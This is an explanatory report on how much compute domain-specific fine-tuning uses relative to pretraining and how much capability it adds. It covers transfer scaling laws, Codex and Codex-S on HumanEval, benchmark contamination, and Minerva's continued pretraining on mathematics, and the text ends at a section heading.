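# Domain-specific and small-dataset fine-tuning: how much capability it adds for how little compute

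## How the cost and the gain of further training are measured

Fine-tuning is the further training of a machine-learning model on a narrower body of data than the one it was first trained on. It became common with language models because their initial training is so expensive. A developer who wants a model for Python or competition mathematics can start from a general model and do only the further training. The added data ranges from billions of tokens (word fragments) down to a thousand hand-picked examples. The further training of OpenAI's code model Codex, in 2021, used about a third as many tokens as all the training of its general predecessor. For LIMA, a chat model from Meta in 2023, the figure was under a thousandth of one per cent. These fractions differ by a factor of more than 10,000, so any claim that specialisation takes little compute needs measurements of both the compute used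 relative to the original training and how much the model improved.

### Pretraining and what comes after it

A language model uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token. In pretraining, the first and usually largest training run, developers feed the model broad text and adjust the parameters so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. This lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. A probability of one half gives a loss of one bit, and a probability of one eighth gives a loss of three bits. Pretraining produces a base model.

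In continued pretraining, the model still learns to predict the next token, but from a large corpus in one domain, such as source code or scientific papers. The corpus typically contains billions of tokens.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses pairs of prompts and desired responses. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, write its loss as −log p(y|x), averaged over the demonstrations, where x is the prompt and y the response. This is still next-token prediction, conditioned on the prompt. Sometimes the loss is the same as in pretraining. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, fine-tuned GPT-3 this way on about 7,500 worked problems for 20 epochs (full passes through the dataset). Continued pretraining and SFT therefore differ mostly in the amount of data, its format and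 who wrote it. Researchers often use "fine-tuning" for both, as the makers of Codex did.

### Counting the compute

To process one token, a model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, the compute is

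C ≈ 6 × N × D

The count comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). That paper leaves the embedding parameters, which translate tokens into numbers and back, out of N, whereas the later "Chinchilla" study counted all parameters, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out. It also drops a term that grows with the length of the text. By the 2020 paper's formula, this term adds a fraction of roughly (sequence length) ÷ (12 × model width), so a model 5,000 units wide needs a fifth more compute per token than the rule predicts when the sequences are 12,000 tokens long. The correction matters for training on long chains of reasoning, but it doesn't change the order of magnitude.

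The compute share is the compute of the further training divided by the compute used to pretrain the same model. Both runs have the same N, so 6 and N cancel:

compute share = (dataset tokens × epochs) ÷ pretraining tokens

Pretraining a hypothetical model with 8 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 9.6 × 10²² operations. Continued pretraining for one pass over 20 billion tokens of mathematics takes 1% of that compute. Supervised fine-tuning for five passes over 1,000 examples of 5,000 tokens each processes 25 million tokens and takes 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. This is 0.00125% of the pretraining compute, or 1/800 of the compute for continued pretraining.

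Example length is usually the least certain part of such calculations, because many papers omit it. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues sampled 100 demonstrations from one OpenAI dataset to estimate an average of 800 tokens each. For another dataset, they assumed that every example filled the model's 2,048-token window. When training runs for more than one epoch, each repeated token takes as much compute as a new one but teaches the model less. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) describes a scaling law in which the value of repeated tokens decays exponentially.

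Measuring fine-tuning data as a share of pretraining data can also mislead, because the share depends on the size of the pretraining run. The same 25 million tokens are 0.008% of GPT-3's 300-billion-token run and 0.00017% of a 15-trillion-token run. If the share falls over the years, it may only be because pretraining has grown.

### Tests and scores

Five tests recur in the literature on small-scale specialisation.

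- HumanEval consists of 164 Python problems with unit tests that a program must pass; Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already held solutions to many published ones.
- GSM8K, from Cobbe and colleagues, has 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic.
- MATH, from Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, has 12,500 competition problems with automatic checking of the final answer; on a sample of 20, a student who disliked mathematics scored 40% and a three-time Olympiad gold medallist 90%.
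- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong high-school students with 15 questions per paper, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer.
- GPQA Diamond has 198 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, at graduate level.

AIME scores are noisy because a year's two papers contain only 30 questions in total, and each answer changes the score by more than three percentage points. Any public test also carries a risk of contamination, the presence of test questions or near-copies in the training data.

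The simplest score is pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. To estimate pass@k with less noise, Chen and colleagues drew n = 200 samples per problem, counted the c correct ones and computed 1 − (n−c choose k) ÷ (n choose k), the chance that at least one of k samples picked from the n is correct. Pass@k can be much higher than pass@1. On one HumanEval problem, undoing a scrambling of letters in groups of three, the 12-billion-parameter Codex had a 0.5% chance of success per attempt, but a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts.

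In majority voting, the model answers many times and submits its most common final answer, so unlike pass@k, the method doesn't assume that something can pick out the right attempt. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced it as self-consistency. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) explains that it works because a problem has many possible wrong answers but few right ones, so correct answers accumulate. In that paper, Google's largest Minerva model scored 33.6% on MATH with one answer per problem and 50.3% with a vote among 64. The parameters were identical, but the second score took 64 times as much compute. Comparing a voted score with a single-attempt score therefore mixes the effect of training with the effect of extra attempts.

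### The compute-equivalent gain

Ten points on MATH and ten points on HumanEval are not the same amount of progress. Davidson and colleagues proposed to convert both into a common currency, pretraining compute. Their compute-equivalent gain (CEG) takes four steps:

1. Record the score p of a model pretrained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Record the score p* of a model pretrained with the same C, with the enhancement.
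3. Estimate the compute C′ at which a model without the enhancement would reach p*.
4. Divide. The CEG is C′/C.

Ideally all the models are compute-optimal, meaning that developers split each budget between parameters and tokens in the best way.

Suppose that a family's plain models score 20% at 10²² operations, and that every tenfold increase in compute adds ten points. Fine-tuning raises the 10²²-operation model's score to 27%. That seven-point gain equals 0.7 of a tenfold increase, and 10^0.7 is about 5, so C′ is 5 × 10²² and the CEG is 5. If the fine-tuning had a compute share of 1%, it used 10²⁰ operations to achieve a gain on this test that would otherwise have taken an extra 4 × 10²², or 400 times as many.

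Step 3 causes most of the problems. If a tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds two points instead of ten, the same seven-point improvement has a CEG of about 3,200, even though the fine-tuning hasn't changed. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which is worst when researchers must extrapolate far beyond existing models. In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues projected that a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40% on MATH if the trend at the time continued. If step 3 used that trend, any technique that raised GPT-3, with its 175 billion parameters, to 40% would have a CEG above 10²³, an absurd figure that results from the extrapolation. A safer method gives only a lower bound. If an enhanced small model beats an unenhanced one trained with 20 times the compute, the CEG is above 20.

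A technique's CEG is not a fixed number, because some enhancements help large models more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the gain as a function of scale, f(C), defined so that the better method needs only C/f(C) compute to match the older one at C. The 2023 definition works in the opposite direction and measures how much extra compute the plain model needs to match the enhanced one. The two definitions agree only if the gain is the same at every scale.

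A CEG measures improvement only on the tests used, so even an accurate CEG of 5 does not mean that the model is as good overall as one with five times the pretraining. More pretraining on broad text tends to improve translation, history questions, code and arithmetic together, whereas fine-tuning on mathematics may improve only mathematics. Davidson and colleagues estimated that Toolformer, a model that Meta researchers fine-tuned to call outside tools, had a CEG above 20 on a set of mathematics tests but a CEG of 1, meaning no gain, on translation, although one of its tools was a translator. Authors also choose which test results to publish, and they seldom include tests on which their method made no difference.

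### What the compute share leaves out

The compute share counts only the successful training run. The full cost also includes failed runs, data selection, human writing, any teacher model that produced the examples, and the extra compute needed for the trained model's longer answers. For very small datasets, these additions can far exceed the cost of the training itself.

Human labour is the easiest input to overlook. Davidson and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning on 800,000 human labels, each marking one step of model-written mathematics as right or wrong, took about 0.001% of the compute used for pretraining. At five seconds a label, the marking would take over 1,100 hours.

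Suppose a teacher model with 400 billion parameters writes the 1,000 examples for the invented 8-billion-parameter model. Generating text needs only the forward pass, which takes two operations per parameter per token, so the teacher uses 4 × 10¹⁸ operations to generate 5 million tokens. That is more than three times the compute of the fine-tuning, or more than 160 times if the developers generate 50 examples for each one they keep. Pretraining the teacher also took compute. The method needs a stronger model to copy from, so it cannot improve the strongest model there is.

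The compute for longer answers also adds up quickly. If fine-tuning teaches the model to write 5,000 tokens of reasoning where it used to write 500, each answer takes an extra 7.2 × 10¹³ operations. After about 17,000 answers, the extra writing has used more compute than the fine-tuning did. This hardly matters to a laboratory that wants to demonstrate an ability once, but for a company with millions of users the extra writing is most of the total compute.

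### Elicitation and teaching

Training can raise a model's score by teaching it an ability it lacked or by eliciting one, which means making the model do reliably what it could already do in some sense. The higher score alone doesn't show which happened. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, stress that both cases can start from the same score, because a model can fail a task whether the ability is hidden or absent. The difference matters for safety because someone with little data and compute may be able to unlock a dangerous ability that the model already has, while teaching it a new one takes more.

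Li and Liu distinguish elicitation from creation, their word for teaching, by asking which behaviours the base model can reach within a finite budget of attempts and search. The budget matters because a language model gives nearly every string of text some probability, so almost any behaviour is possible in principle. Some reachable behaviours appear in ordinary use, while others are rare enough to be missed at pass@1 but appear among many samples. Training that makes the rare ones common is still elicitation, even if the score rises sharply. Training is creation when ordinary sampling does not reach the behaviour, because the solution needs a long run of unlikely steps or information that the model never had. They add that the name of the method does not determine which has happened, since supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions can pass on behaviour that the student would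 not have produced alone.

Comparing the fine-tuned model's pass@1 with the base model's pass@k can help show whether fine-tuning added capability or only reliability. A base model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, so a fine-tuned model that solves it 60% of the time may have gained only reliability. This check works well for code with thorough tests but poorly for multiple choice, where 100 blind guesses among four options will almost certainly include the right one. Fine-tuning can also reduce the range of problems a model can solve. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model for up to 100 epochs, its single-attempt score kept rising, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 attempts peaked within the first few epochs and then fell.

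Donoway and colleagues offer a second approach, which measures how much a model has to learn from the data to reach its final score. Their excess description length adds up the loss on each new example just before the model trains on it, then subtracts the loss the finished model would have on the same number of unseen examples. Suppose two models both start at 2 bits per example and end at 0.5 after 100 examples. One drops to 0.5 after the first example, for a total excess of 1.5 bits. The other improves steadily, for a total of about 75. Their scores before and after training are identical, but the first pattern suggests elicitation and the second suggests teaching. A single example can be enough if the model already has several candidate ways to do a task and only needs to learn which one to use. Asked for 2 + 2, it might reply "4" or "a simple addition problem", and one demonstration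 shows it which kind of reply is wanted. Learning the expected format produces a similar early drop, so Donoway and colleagues advise scoring only the answer itself.

Experiments support the distinction. *Bits That Count*, the empirical companion to that theory, found that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. A hundred parameters at 16 bits each hold 200 bytes, about two lines of text, so the model must already have contained nearly everything it needed for that half of the improvement.

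## Training text models on code: the transfer law and Codex (2021)

In 2021 OpenAI published two studies of language models trained first on English and then on Python. One gave a formula for how much the English training helps. The other introduced Codex, a version of which powered the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. The Codex team was surprised to find that, with enough Python to train on, starting with English made no difference to the final model's performance. The formula from the first study helps explain this result.

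### What pretraining on text is worth in Python

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) trained transformers on Python from three starting points. Some models started from random parameters and trained only on Python. Some trained first on English from web pages, Wikipedia and books. The rest trained first on an equal mix of English and code in other languages, such as C, Java and JavaScript. The researchers varied both model size and the amount of Python by about four orders of magnitude, and measured the loss on held-out Python files.

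They expressed the benefit of pretraining as an amount of data. Suppose that a pretrained model trains on D_F characters of Python and reaches a certain loss. A model of the same size that starts from scratch needs more Python to reach the same loss, and the additional amount is the effective data transferred, D_T. When Python is scarce, D_T follows a power law:

D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

N is the number of non-embedding parameters. For transfer from text to Python, the best fit was k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38.

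For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, about as much as a few long program files, N^β is about 774 and D_F^α about 9.7. D_T is then 19,000 × 9.7 × 774, or roughly 142 million characters, so the pretraining was worth about 475 times as much Python as the model trained on. The paper's own illustration of this example puts the ratio at approximately 1,000. Rounding in the published coefficients explains a difference of at most 20%. The rest is probably scatter, since one formula fitted to runs of very different sizes may not match any single run exactly. Estimates from the law should be treated as accurate to within a factor of two or three.

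The ratio falls quickly as the Python dataset grows. For the same 40-million-parameter model, the formula gives:

| Python used in fine-tuning (characters) | Effective data transferred (characters) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 142 million | 475 |
| 3 million | 215 million | 72 |
| 30 million | 326 million | 11 |
| 300 million | 494 million | 1.6 |

Because α is only 0.18, ten times as much Python raises D_T by a factor of 1.5, so the ratio of D_T to the amount of Python falls by a factor of 6.6. Pretraining on text therefore acts almost like adding a fixed amount of Python, which helps a developer with one megabyte of code far more than one with a hundred gigabytes.

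Larger models benefit more from pretraining. Increasing the parameters tenfold multiplies D_T by 2.4, about the same effect as increasing the fine-tuning data a hundredfold. With a small, fixed amount of Python, models trained from scratch stopped improving with size, while pretrained models kept improving.

Hernandez and colleagues interpreted α as a measure of how different two kinds of data are, with a smaller α meaning more similar. Pretraining on the mix of English and other programming languages gave k = 210,000 and α = 0.096, with β unchanged. In the 40-million-parameter example, this raises D_T to about 546 million characters, nearly four times the value for text alone. For a model the size of GPT-3 that had not trained on Python, they estimated by extrapolation that text pretraining was equivalent to training on 370 million characters of Python, and mixed pretraining to 4.1 billion.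 They called this tenfold increase modest, given that half of the pretraining data was now code, and concluded that training on Python is much better than training on other programming languages.

Some of this transfer could have come from stray Python in the English text. The larger models performed as if about 0.3% of the text had been Python. To check, the researchers mixed in 0.3% Python. If the text had already contained that much, the effective amount of Python should have doubled, but it rose 4.5 times. Most of the original transfer therefore came from the English.

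### Ossification

The power law holds only while data is scarce. For each model size, Hernandez and colleagues estimated how much Python the model would need to reach 99% of the performance it could reach with unlimited Python, and the law fit well only below a tenth of that amount. With much more data, pretraining did harm. Once models with a million parameters had more than about 100 million characters of Python, they reached a lower loss when trained from scratch than when pretrained first. Small pretrained models never caught up with those trained from scratch, even with 10 or 100 times the data they should have needed.

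The researchers called this ossification. They suggested that pretraining acts as a bad starting point because it leaves the parameters in a position that suits English, and further training has trouble moving them out of it. They took their training settings from earlier work on text and didn't test whether better settings would fix the problem. They also warned that large models might behave differently. So ossification is well documented for very small models with abundant data, but it gives little reason to expect harm from fine-tuning a model with billions of parameters on a thousand examples.

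### A law that includes the amount of pretraining

The 2021 formula has no term for how long the pretraining lasted, so it can't tell a developer whether to spend the next dollar on general text or on specialised data. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, took up that question for the research organisation Epoch AI. He used Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters whose developers had saved copies at many points during pretraining. He fine-tuned 15 of these copies on small samples from five datasets, in 750 runs, and fitted the resulting losses with a formula from earlier work on images:

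L = (A × p^−α + G) × f^−β + E

Here p is the number of pretraining steps, f the amount of fine-tuning data, and E the loss that no amount of training removes. The constants α and β are unrelated to those of 2021. As pretraining continues, the term with p shrinks towards zero and leaves G, which Barnett calls the transfer gap. Only fine-tuning data can reduce the loss due to G.

The gap differed widely between datasets, from 0.17 for recent mathematics papers to 2.57 for an encyclopedia of invented people written by GPT-3.5. At the end of Pythia's pretraining, after 143,000 steps, the fitted values imply that doubling the fine-tuning data would cut the removable loss on the encyclopedia by 8%. Doubling the pretraining would cut it by less than 1%, because general text contains nothing about the invented people. For the mathematics papers, doubling the fine-tuning data would cut the removable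 loss by 4%, and doubling the pretraining would cut it by 8%. However, doubling the pretraining would take another 300 billion tokens, while Barnett's largest fine-tuning samples had only 1,100, so even for mathematics, specialised data reduces the loss far more per added token.

A small gap does not always mean that two kinds of data are similar. The genome of a house cat had a gap of only 0.55, less than a quarter of the encyclopedia's. Barnett attributes this to the genome having little structure to learn, so that neither kind of training could improve the model much. He tested only one model size and very small samples, so his formula supports no conclusion about fine-tuning on billions of tokens. The theory is also unfinished. In *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning*, Shabanzadeh and Wu (2026) were still asking when pretraining changes the rate at which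 a simple statistical method improves with data.

### Codex and its compute share

Codex had far more data than any run in the transfer study. In May 2020 Chen and colleagues collected 179 GB of Python from 54 million public GitHub repositories. They removed files that looked machine-generated or had very long lines, which left 159 GB. They then fine-tuned GPT models with up to 12 billion parameters to predict the next token of this code, for 100 billion tokens.

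GPT-3's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, was inefficient on code because it used many tokens for the runs of spaces that mark a Python program's structure. The team added tokens that each stand for a run of a certain length, which cut the number of tokens in the code by about 30%. With the old tokenizer, training on the same files would have taken about 1.4 times as much compute. If a token of code averages three or four characters, 159 GB comes to 40 to 53 billion tokens, so the training probably went over the data about twice.

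According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, every model in that family trained on 300 billion tokens. Fine-tuning Codex on 100 billion tokens therefore took a third as much compute as pretraining. GPT-3's 13-billion-parameter version, presumably the one that Chen and colleagues call 12B, took 2.31 × 10²² operations to pretrain, so fine-tuning it took 7.7 × 10²¹.

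The Codex paper gives a higher estimate of the fine-tuning compute. In a passage on energy use, Chen and colleagues write that the original training took hundreds of petaflop/s-days (one is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day) and that the fine-tuning took "a similar amount". The token counts imply 268 petaflop/s-days for the original training and 89 for the fine-tuning, about a third as much. The passage may include trial runs, or it may just be imprecise. Even by the lower estimate, fine-tuning Codex took a substantial share of the original compute.

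### A gain that starts from zero

With one attempt per problem, the 12-billion-parameter GPT model solved 0% of HumanEval, Codex-12B solved 28.8%, and Codex-300M, a fortieth of the size of Codex-12B, solved 13.2%. Larger models still did better after training on code, and the loss on unseen Python fell by about a quarter for every tenfold increase in parameters.

Codex did worse outside HumanEval. On APPS, a collection of contest problems that ask for whole programs instead of single functions, Codex-12B solved 4.1% of the introductory problems and 0.02% of the hardest with one attempt at each. It also did worse as instructions became longer. In an artificial test that chained simple text operations, such as converting to lowercase or deleting every third character, each added step cut the success rate by a factor of two to three. Chen and colleagues noted that Codex had trained on hundreds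 of millions of lines of code, yet they expected a strong student to solve more of the problems after one introductory course.

The jump from 0% to 28.8% is hard to convert into a compute-equivalent gain. All the GPT models scored near zero, so there is no trend from which to estimate how much compute a GPT model would need to reach 28.8%.

The results give only a lower bound on the gain. Codex-300M beat a plain model with 40 times as many parameters, so if both had the usual 300 billion tokens of pretraining, its gain is above 40. Codex-12M also beat that plain model, with a score of 2.0%, which by the same reasoning puts its gain above 1,000. The bound depends mostly on which models the team happened to train, so it is weak evidence of how effective the fine-tuning was, and the Codex-12M figure is based on about three solved problems out of 164.

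A model that scores zero can also have partial ability. Chen and colleagues report that GPT-3 could already write simple programs from a description, which was why they tried Codex. HumanEval's problems were too hard for that ability to raise GPT-3's score.

### Why starting from GPT-3 did not help

Chen and colleagues had expected the English in GPT-3 to help Codex understand the instructions in HumanEval's problems, but models that started from GPT-3 ended up no better than models trained on the Python from scratch. The team suggests this is because the Python dataset was so large. The models that started from GPT-3 did converge faster, so the team used GPT-3 as the starting point for all later experiments.

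The transfer law also predicts little benefit from starting with GPT-3. For 12 billion parameters and 159 billion characters, the formula gives a D_T of about 13 billion characters, so the pretraining was worth only 8% more Python. The exact figure means little because these values are well beyond the range of models and datasets that the formula fits, but the benefit is clearly far smaller than in the small example, where pretraining was worth hundreds of times the available data. Codex-12B also shows no sign of ossification, since starting from GPT-3 did not make the final model worse. The lack of benefit from pretraining does not hold for every code model, as Meta's researchers later reported that starting from a general model helped Code Llama.

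Fine-tuning with a low compute share reduces the compute needed for a new ability when pretraining has already supplied most of that ability. The share of a third means something different here, because Codex got its programming ability from the Python. GPT-3's pretraining shortened the run on code but was not the source of the 28.8%. Anyone who wanted only a Python model could have skipped the 300 billion tokens of text and trained for longer on code.

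This result is also strong evidence that the training taught Codex to program, rather than only eliciting what GPT-3 could already do, because a score that a model can reach without pretraining can't depend on abilities from pretraining. The scores for repeated attempts support the same conclusion. With 100 attempts per problem on HumanEval, GPT models of up to roughly 3 billion parameters still solved close to 0%, while Codex-2.5B solved 59.5%.

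### How much came from seeing any code at all

The GPT models had little code in their pretraining data, so comparing them with Codex mixes the effect of training on any code with the effect of a long run on Python alone. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, helps separate these effects. It trained on the Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources. According to *The Pile* (2021), code from GitHub makes up 7.59% of the collection, or about 102 GB in many languages.

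GPT-J, a general model whose training data was 8% code, solved 11.4% of HumanEval according to the abstract of the Codex paper, and 11.6% according to its results table. A Codex model of the same size would have scored around 25%, judging by the 2.5- and 12-billion-parameter versions, so GPT-J scored nearly half as much with no extra training on code. Reaching the higher score took substantial compute, since Codex's additional training on Python used a third as much as its pretraining. Specialised training also greatly reduced the model size needed, because a Codex model with a twentieth of GPT-J's parameters did about as well.

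Different teams built GPT-J and Codex, with different data and tokenizers, so this split is rough. *CodeGen* (2022) offers a cleaner one because it trained the same models in three stages, first on the Pile, then on code in several languages, and then on Python only. HumanEval scores rose substantially with each stage. *CodeGeeX* (2023) lists the results for the later stages beside those of Codex.

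| Model | Training on code | One attempt | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-12B | Little | 0% | not reported |
| GPT-J, 6B | 8% of pretraining | 11.6% | 27.7% |
| CodeGen-Multi, 16B | Further training, several languages | 19.2% | 55.2% |
| CodeGen-Mono, 16B | The same, then Python only | 29.3% | 75.0% |
| Codex-12B | Further training, Python only | 28.8% | 72.3% |

For the 16-billion-parameter CodeGen, the last stage of training, on Python, added ten points. The other 19, about two thirds of the score, came from earlier training on general text and mixed code. Most of the gap between GPT-12B and Codex came from training on substantial amounts of code of any kind, rather than on Python in particular.

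### Codex-S: fifty thousand problems

Much of the Python on GitHub, such as configuration files, scripts and files that only store data, looks nothing like the problems in HumanEval. Chen and colleagues therefore created Codex-S by giving Codex a second, much smaller round of training on self-contained functions, each with a description and a correct solution.

About 10,000 of the training problems came from programming contests and interview practice websites. These sites often keep their tests secret, so the team built tests from the examples in the problem statements, or submitted wrong solutions to find out what the hidden tests checked. Another 40,000 or so came from open-source projects. Many projects run automatic tests whenever someone changes the code, and the team recorded each function's inputs and outputs during those tests. They then used the recordings to test whether a model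 had written the function correctly.

To remove vague or impossible problems, the team had Codex-12B attempt each one 100 times and dropped those it never solved. Supervised fine-tuning on the remaining problems raised the model's score from 28.8% to 37.7%.

According to the paper, this training used fewer than 10 billion tokens, which is under 3.3% of GPT-3's pretraining. The true figure is probably much lower. If a problem and its solution average 500 tokens, the whole dataset has 25 million tokens, and even ten passes over it would equal 0.08% of GPT-3's pretraining. In that case, preparing the data may have taken more compute than the training. Five million attempts of 200 tokens each total a billion tokens, and generating them takes as much compute as training on about 330 million. The team also repeated the check several times. On either estimate, Codex-S gained nine points with at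 most a tenth of the compute used to gain the first 29.

Most of the evidence suggests that this second step elicited ability that Codex already had. The filter kept only problems that Codex-12B could solve within 100 attempts. Codex-12B also solved 46.8% of HumanEval within ten attempts, well above the 37.7% that Codex-S reached with one. And the gain was larger at one attempt, nine points, than at 100 attempts, where the score rose from 72.3% to 77.5%. The smaller models, however, may have learned something new from the 50,000 problems. Averaged over all sizes, the gain was 6.5 points at one attempt and 15.1 points at 100, so the small versions began to solve problems that they had previously failed 100 times in a row.

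Part of the gain also reflects how closely the training data resembled the test. HumanEval's problems are about as hard as easy interview questions, and a fifth of the training problems came from contest and interview sites. Without further training, Codex-S solved 44.5% of the problems when it generated 100 solutions to each and submitted the one with the highest average probability per token. That was nearly seven points more than it solved with a single solution per problem, but each answer took 100 times as much compute.

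### HumanEval since 2021

HumanEval no longer distinguishes between strong models. Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) report in *Vibe Coding* that the leading models score 95% or higher, and they attribute most remaining errors to flaws in the test. Developers now compare coding models mainly on tasks that require changes to a real codebase.

The problems have also leaked into training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four recent base models a HumanEval problem and let them keep writing after they had answered it. Some then wrote out other problems from the test, word for word, with the official solutions. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the test this way and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base 74%, compared with 9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and 7% for Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base. The four models originally scored between 76% and 100% on HumanEval. With every leaked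 problem counted as wrong, ERNIE fell from 100% to 3.7% and MiMo from 98.8% to 25.8%, while DeepSeek still scored 67.8% and Hy3 82.6%. These adjusted scores are minimums, because a model that memorised a solution might also have been able to work it out.

Leaks are less likely to have inflated the 2021 scores, because OpenAI collected Codex's Python training data a year before it released HumanEval. General pretraining has since improved enough that two base models with no separate specialisation step score more than twice as high as Codex-12B did, even when every problem with a detected leak counts as a failure.

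## Minerva and continued pretraining on mathematics (2022)

In June 2022 Google researchers introduced Minerva, a version of the company's general language model PaLM trained further on mathematical and scientific text. PaLM could already do some mathematics, whereas the models Codex started from had solved none of HumanEval. The largest PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, solved 56.5% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K and 8.8% of the competition problems in MATH. Continued pretraining with about 3% of PaLM's original compute raised the MATH score to 33.6%, but the GSM8K score only to 58.8%. Open models such as Llemma and DeepSeekMath later used the same approach.

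### A corpus that kept its formulas

Ordinary data preparation damages mathematical writing because web pages store formulas in markup, which text-extraction programs strip out. In LaTeX, the typesetting language most mathematicians use, Euler's identity is `e^{\pi i} + 1 = 0`. If a cleaning program keeps the characters but loses the formatting, the result is eπi + 1 = 0. A model would then be training on a false equation, since eπi read as a product is about 8.5i. Other programs delete the formula and leave a gap in the sentence. In *Minerva*, team members Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022) explain that keeping the formulas and their formatting lets the model learn standard mathematical notation.

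*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* describes how the researchers built the web half of their corpus. They looked for pages whose code contained traces of MathML, a markup language for formulas, or MathJax, a program that displays formulas in browsers. About 80% of these pages held their formulas in LaTeX or the similar AsciiMath, and the researchers extracted the formulas in that form. They discarded the rest, which generally had only MathML, and all pages that weren't in English. This left 60 GB of text, or 17.5 billion tokens.

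The other half came from arXiv, a server where scientists post papers before publication, usually with the LaTeX source. The team started with 2 million papers and kept 1.2 million, which came to 58 GB or 21 billion tokens. It cut everything before the first section heading and after the start of the bibliography or appendix from each paper, then put the title and abstract back. It also dropped papers that had no section headings or ran to more than 75,000 tokens. The remaining papers averaged 17,500 tokens, over eight times the 2,048 that the models could process at once, so they trained on most papers in pieces.

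The two sources total 38.5 billion tokens, and neither was in PaLM's pretraining data. During training, 47.5% of the text came from the web pages, 47.5% from the papers and 5% from PaLM's original general text, presumably to limit the loss of other abilities.

### Training and compute shares

The team trained Minerva in three sizes, starting from finished PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. They continued PaLM's schedule for the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters), then cut the rate tenfold for a short final stretch of training.

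| Model | Further training (tokens) | Share of pretraining | Operations | Passes over web pages | Passes over papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva 8B | 164 billion | 21% | 8.5 × 10²¹ | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| Minerva 62B | 109 billion | 14% | 4.1 × 10²² | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Minerva 540B | 26 billion | 3.3% | 8.4 × 10²² | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The shares are based on the 780 billion training tokens that Synced's *Google Trains a 540B Parameter Language Model With Pathways, Achieving ‘Breakthrough Performance’* (2022) gives for the largest PaLM, on the assumption that the smaller versions trained on as many. The numbers of passes are calculated from the data mix. For the 8B model, 47.5% of the 164 billion training tokens came from web pages. That is 78 billion tokens, or 4.5 passes over the 17.5 billion available.

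The largest model had the smallest share, 3.3%, but still used the most compute, twice as much as the 62B model and ten times as much as the 8B. Its training ended before it had seen all of either source once, and the researchers call it highly undertrained compared with the other two. More training would probably have raised its scores.

Step counts exaggerate the amount of further training relative to pretraining. The 540B model took 399,000 further steps, more than the 257,000 in its pretraining, but each further step processed only 32 text sequences, compared with an average of about 1,500 in pretraining.

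### Why chip-hours give a higher share

Davidson and colleagues estimated from hardware time that training Minerva 540B took about 10% as much compute as pretraining PaLM. By their estimate, Minerva's training used 1,024 of Google's TPU chips for 29 days, or 710,000 chip-hours, compared with 7.4 million for PaLM. The 10% share is three times what a comparison of training tokens gives.

They probably counted twice as many chips as the team used. The appendix to the Minerva paper lists the hardware as a "v4-1024". In the current naming scheme, described in Google Cloud's *TPU v4*, that number counts processing cores, and each chip has two. If the Minerva team used the same scheme, it had 512 chips and Minerva's share falls to 4.8%. PaLM's total may also be too low. According to *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute*, about half of the budget for PaLM 540B was 4.4 million chip-hours,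 which makes the whole about 8.8 million and Minerva's share 4%.

The appendix also gives the hardware and training time of the smaller models, which allows a check on the chip count. The numbers in the hardware names probably refer to cores, since the 8B and 62B models would then both have run at about 40% of their chips' peak speed of 275 trillion operations per second per chip. If the numbers referred to chips, both models would have run at only 20%, which would be poor for Google, whose PaLM run had reached 57.8% by a slightly more generous measure.

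On that reading, the 540B model ran at only 24% of peak speed, probably because its batch size was 32, a quarter of that used for the smaller models. A large model spread over hundreds of chips needs big batches to keep them busy. The low speed accounts for the rest of the gap. The 3.3% is the compute share as defined earlier, which counts arithmetic, while the 4 to 5% of chip-hours is closer to what the training would have cost in money.

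### Scores with one answer and with a vote

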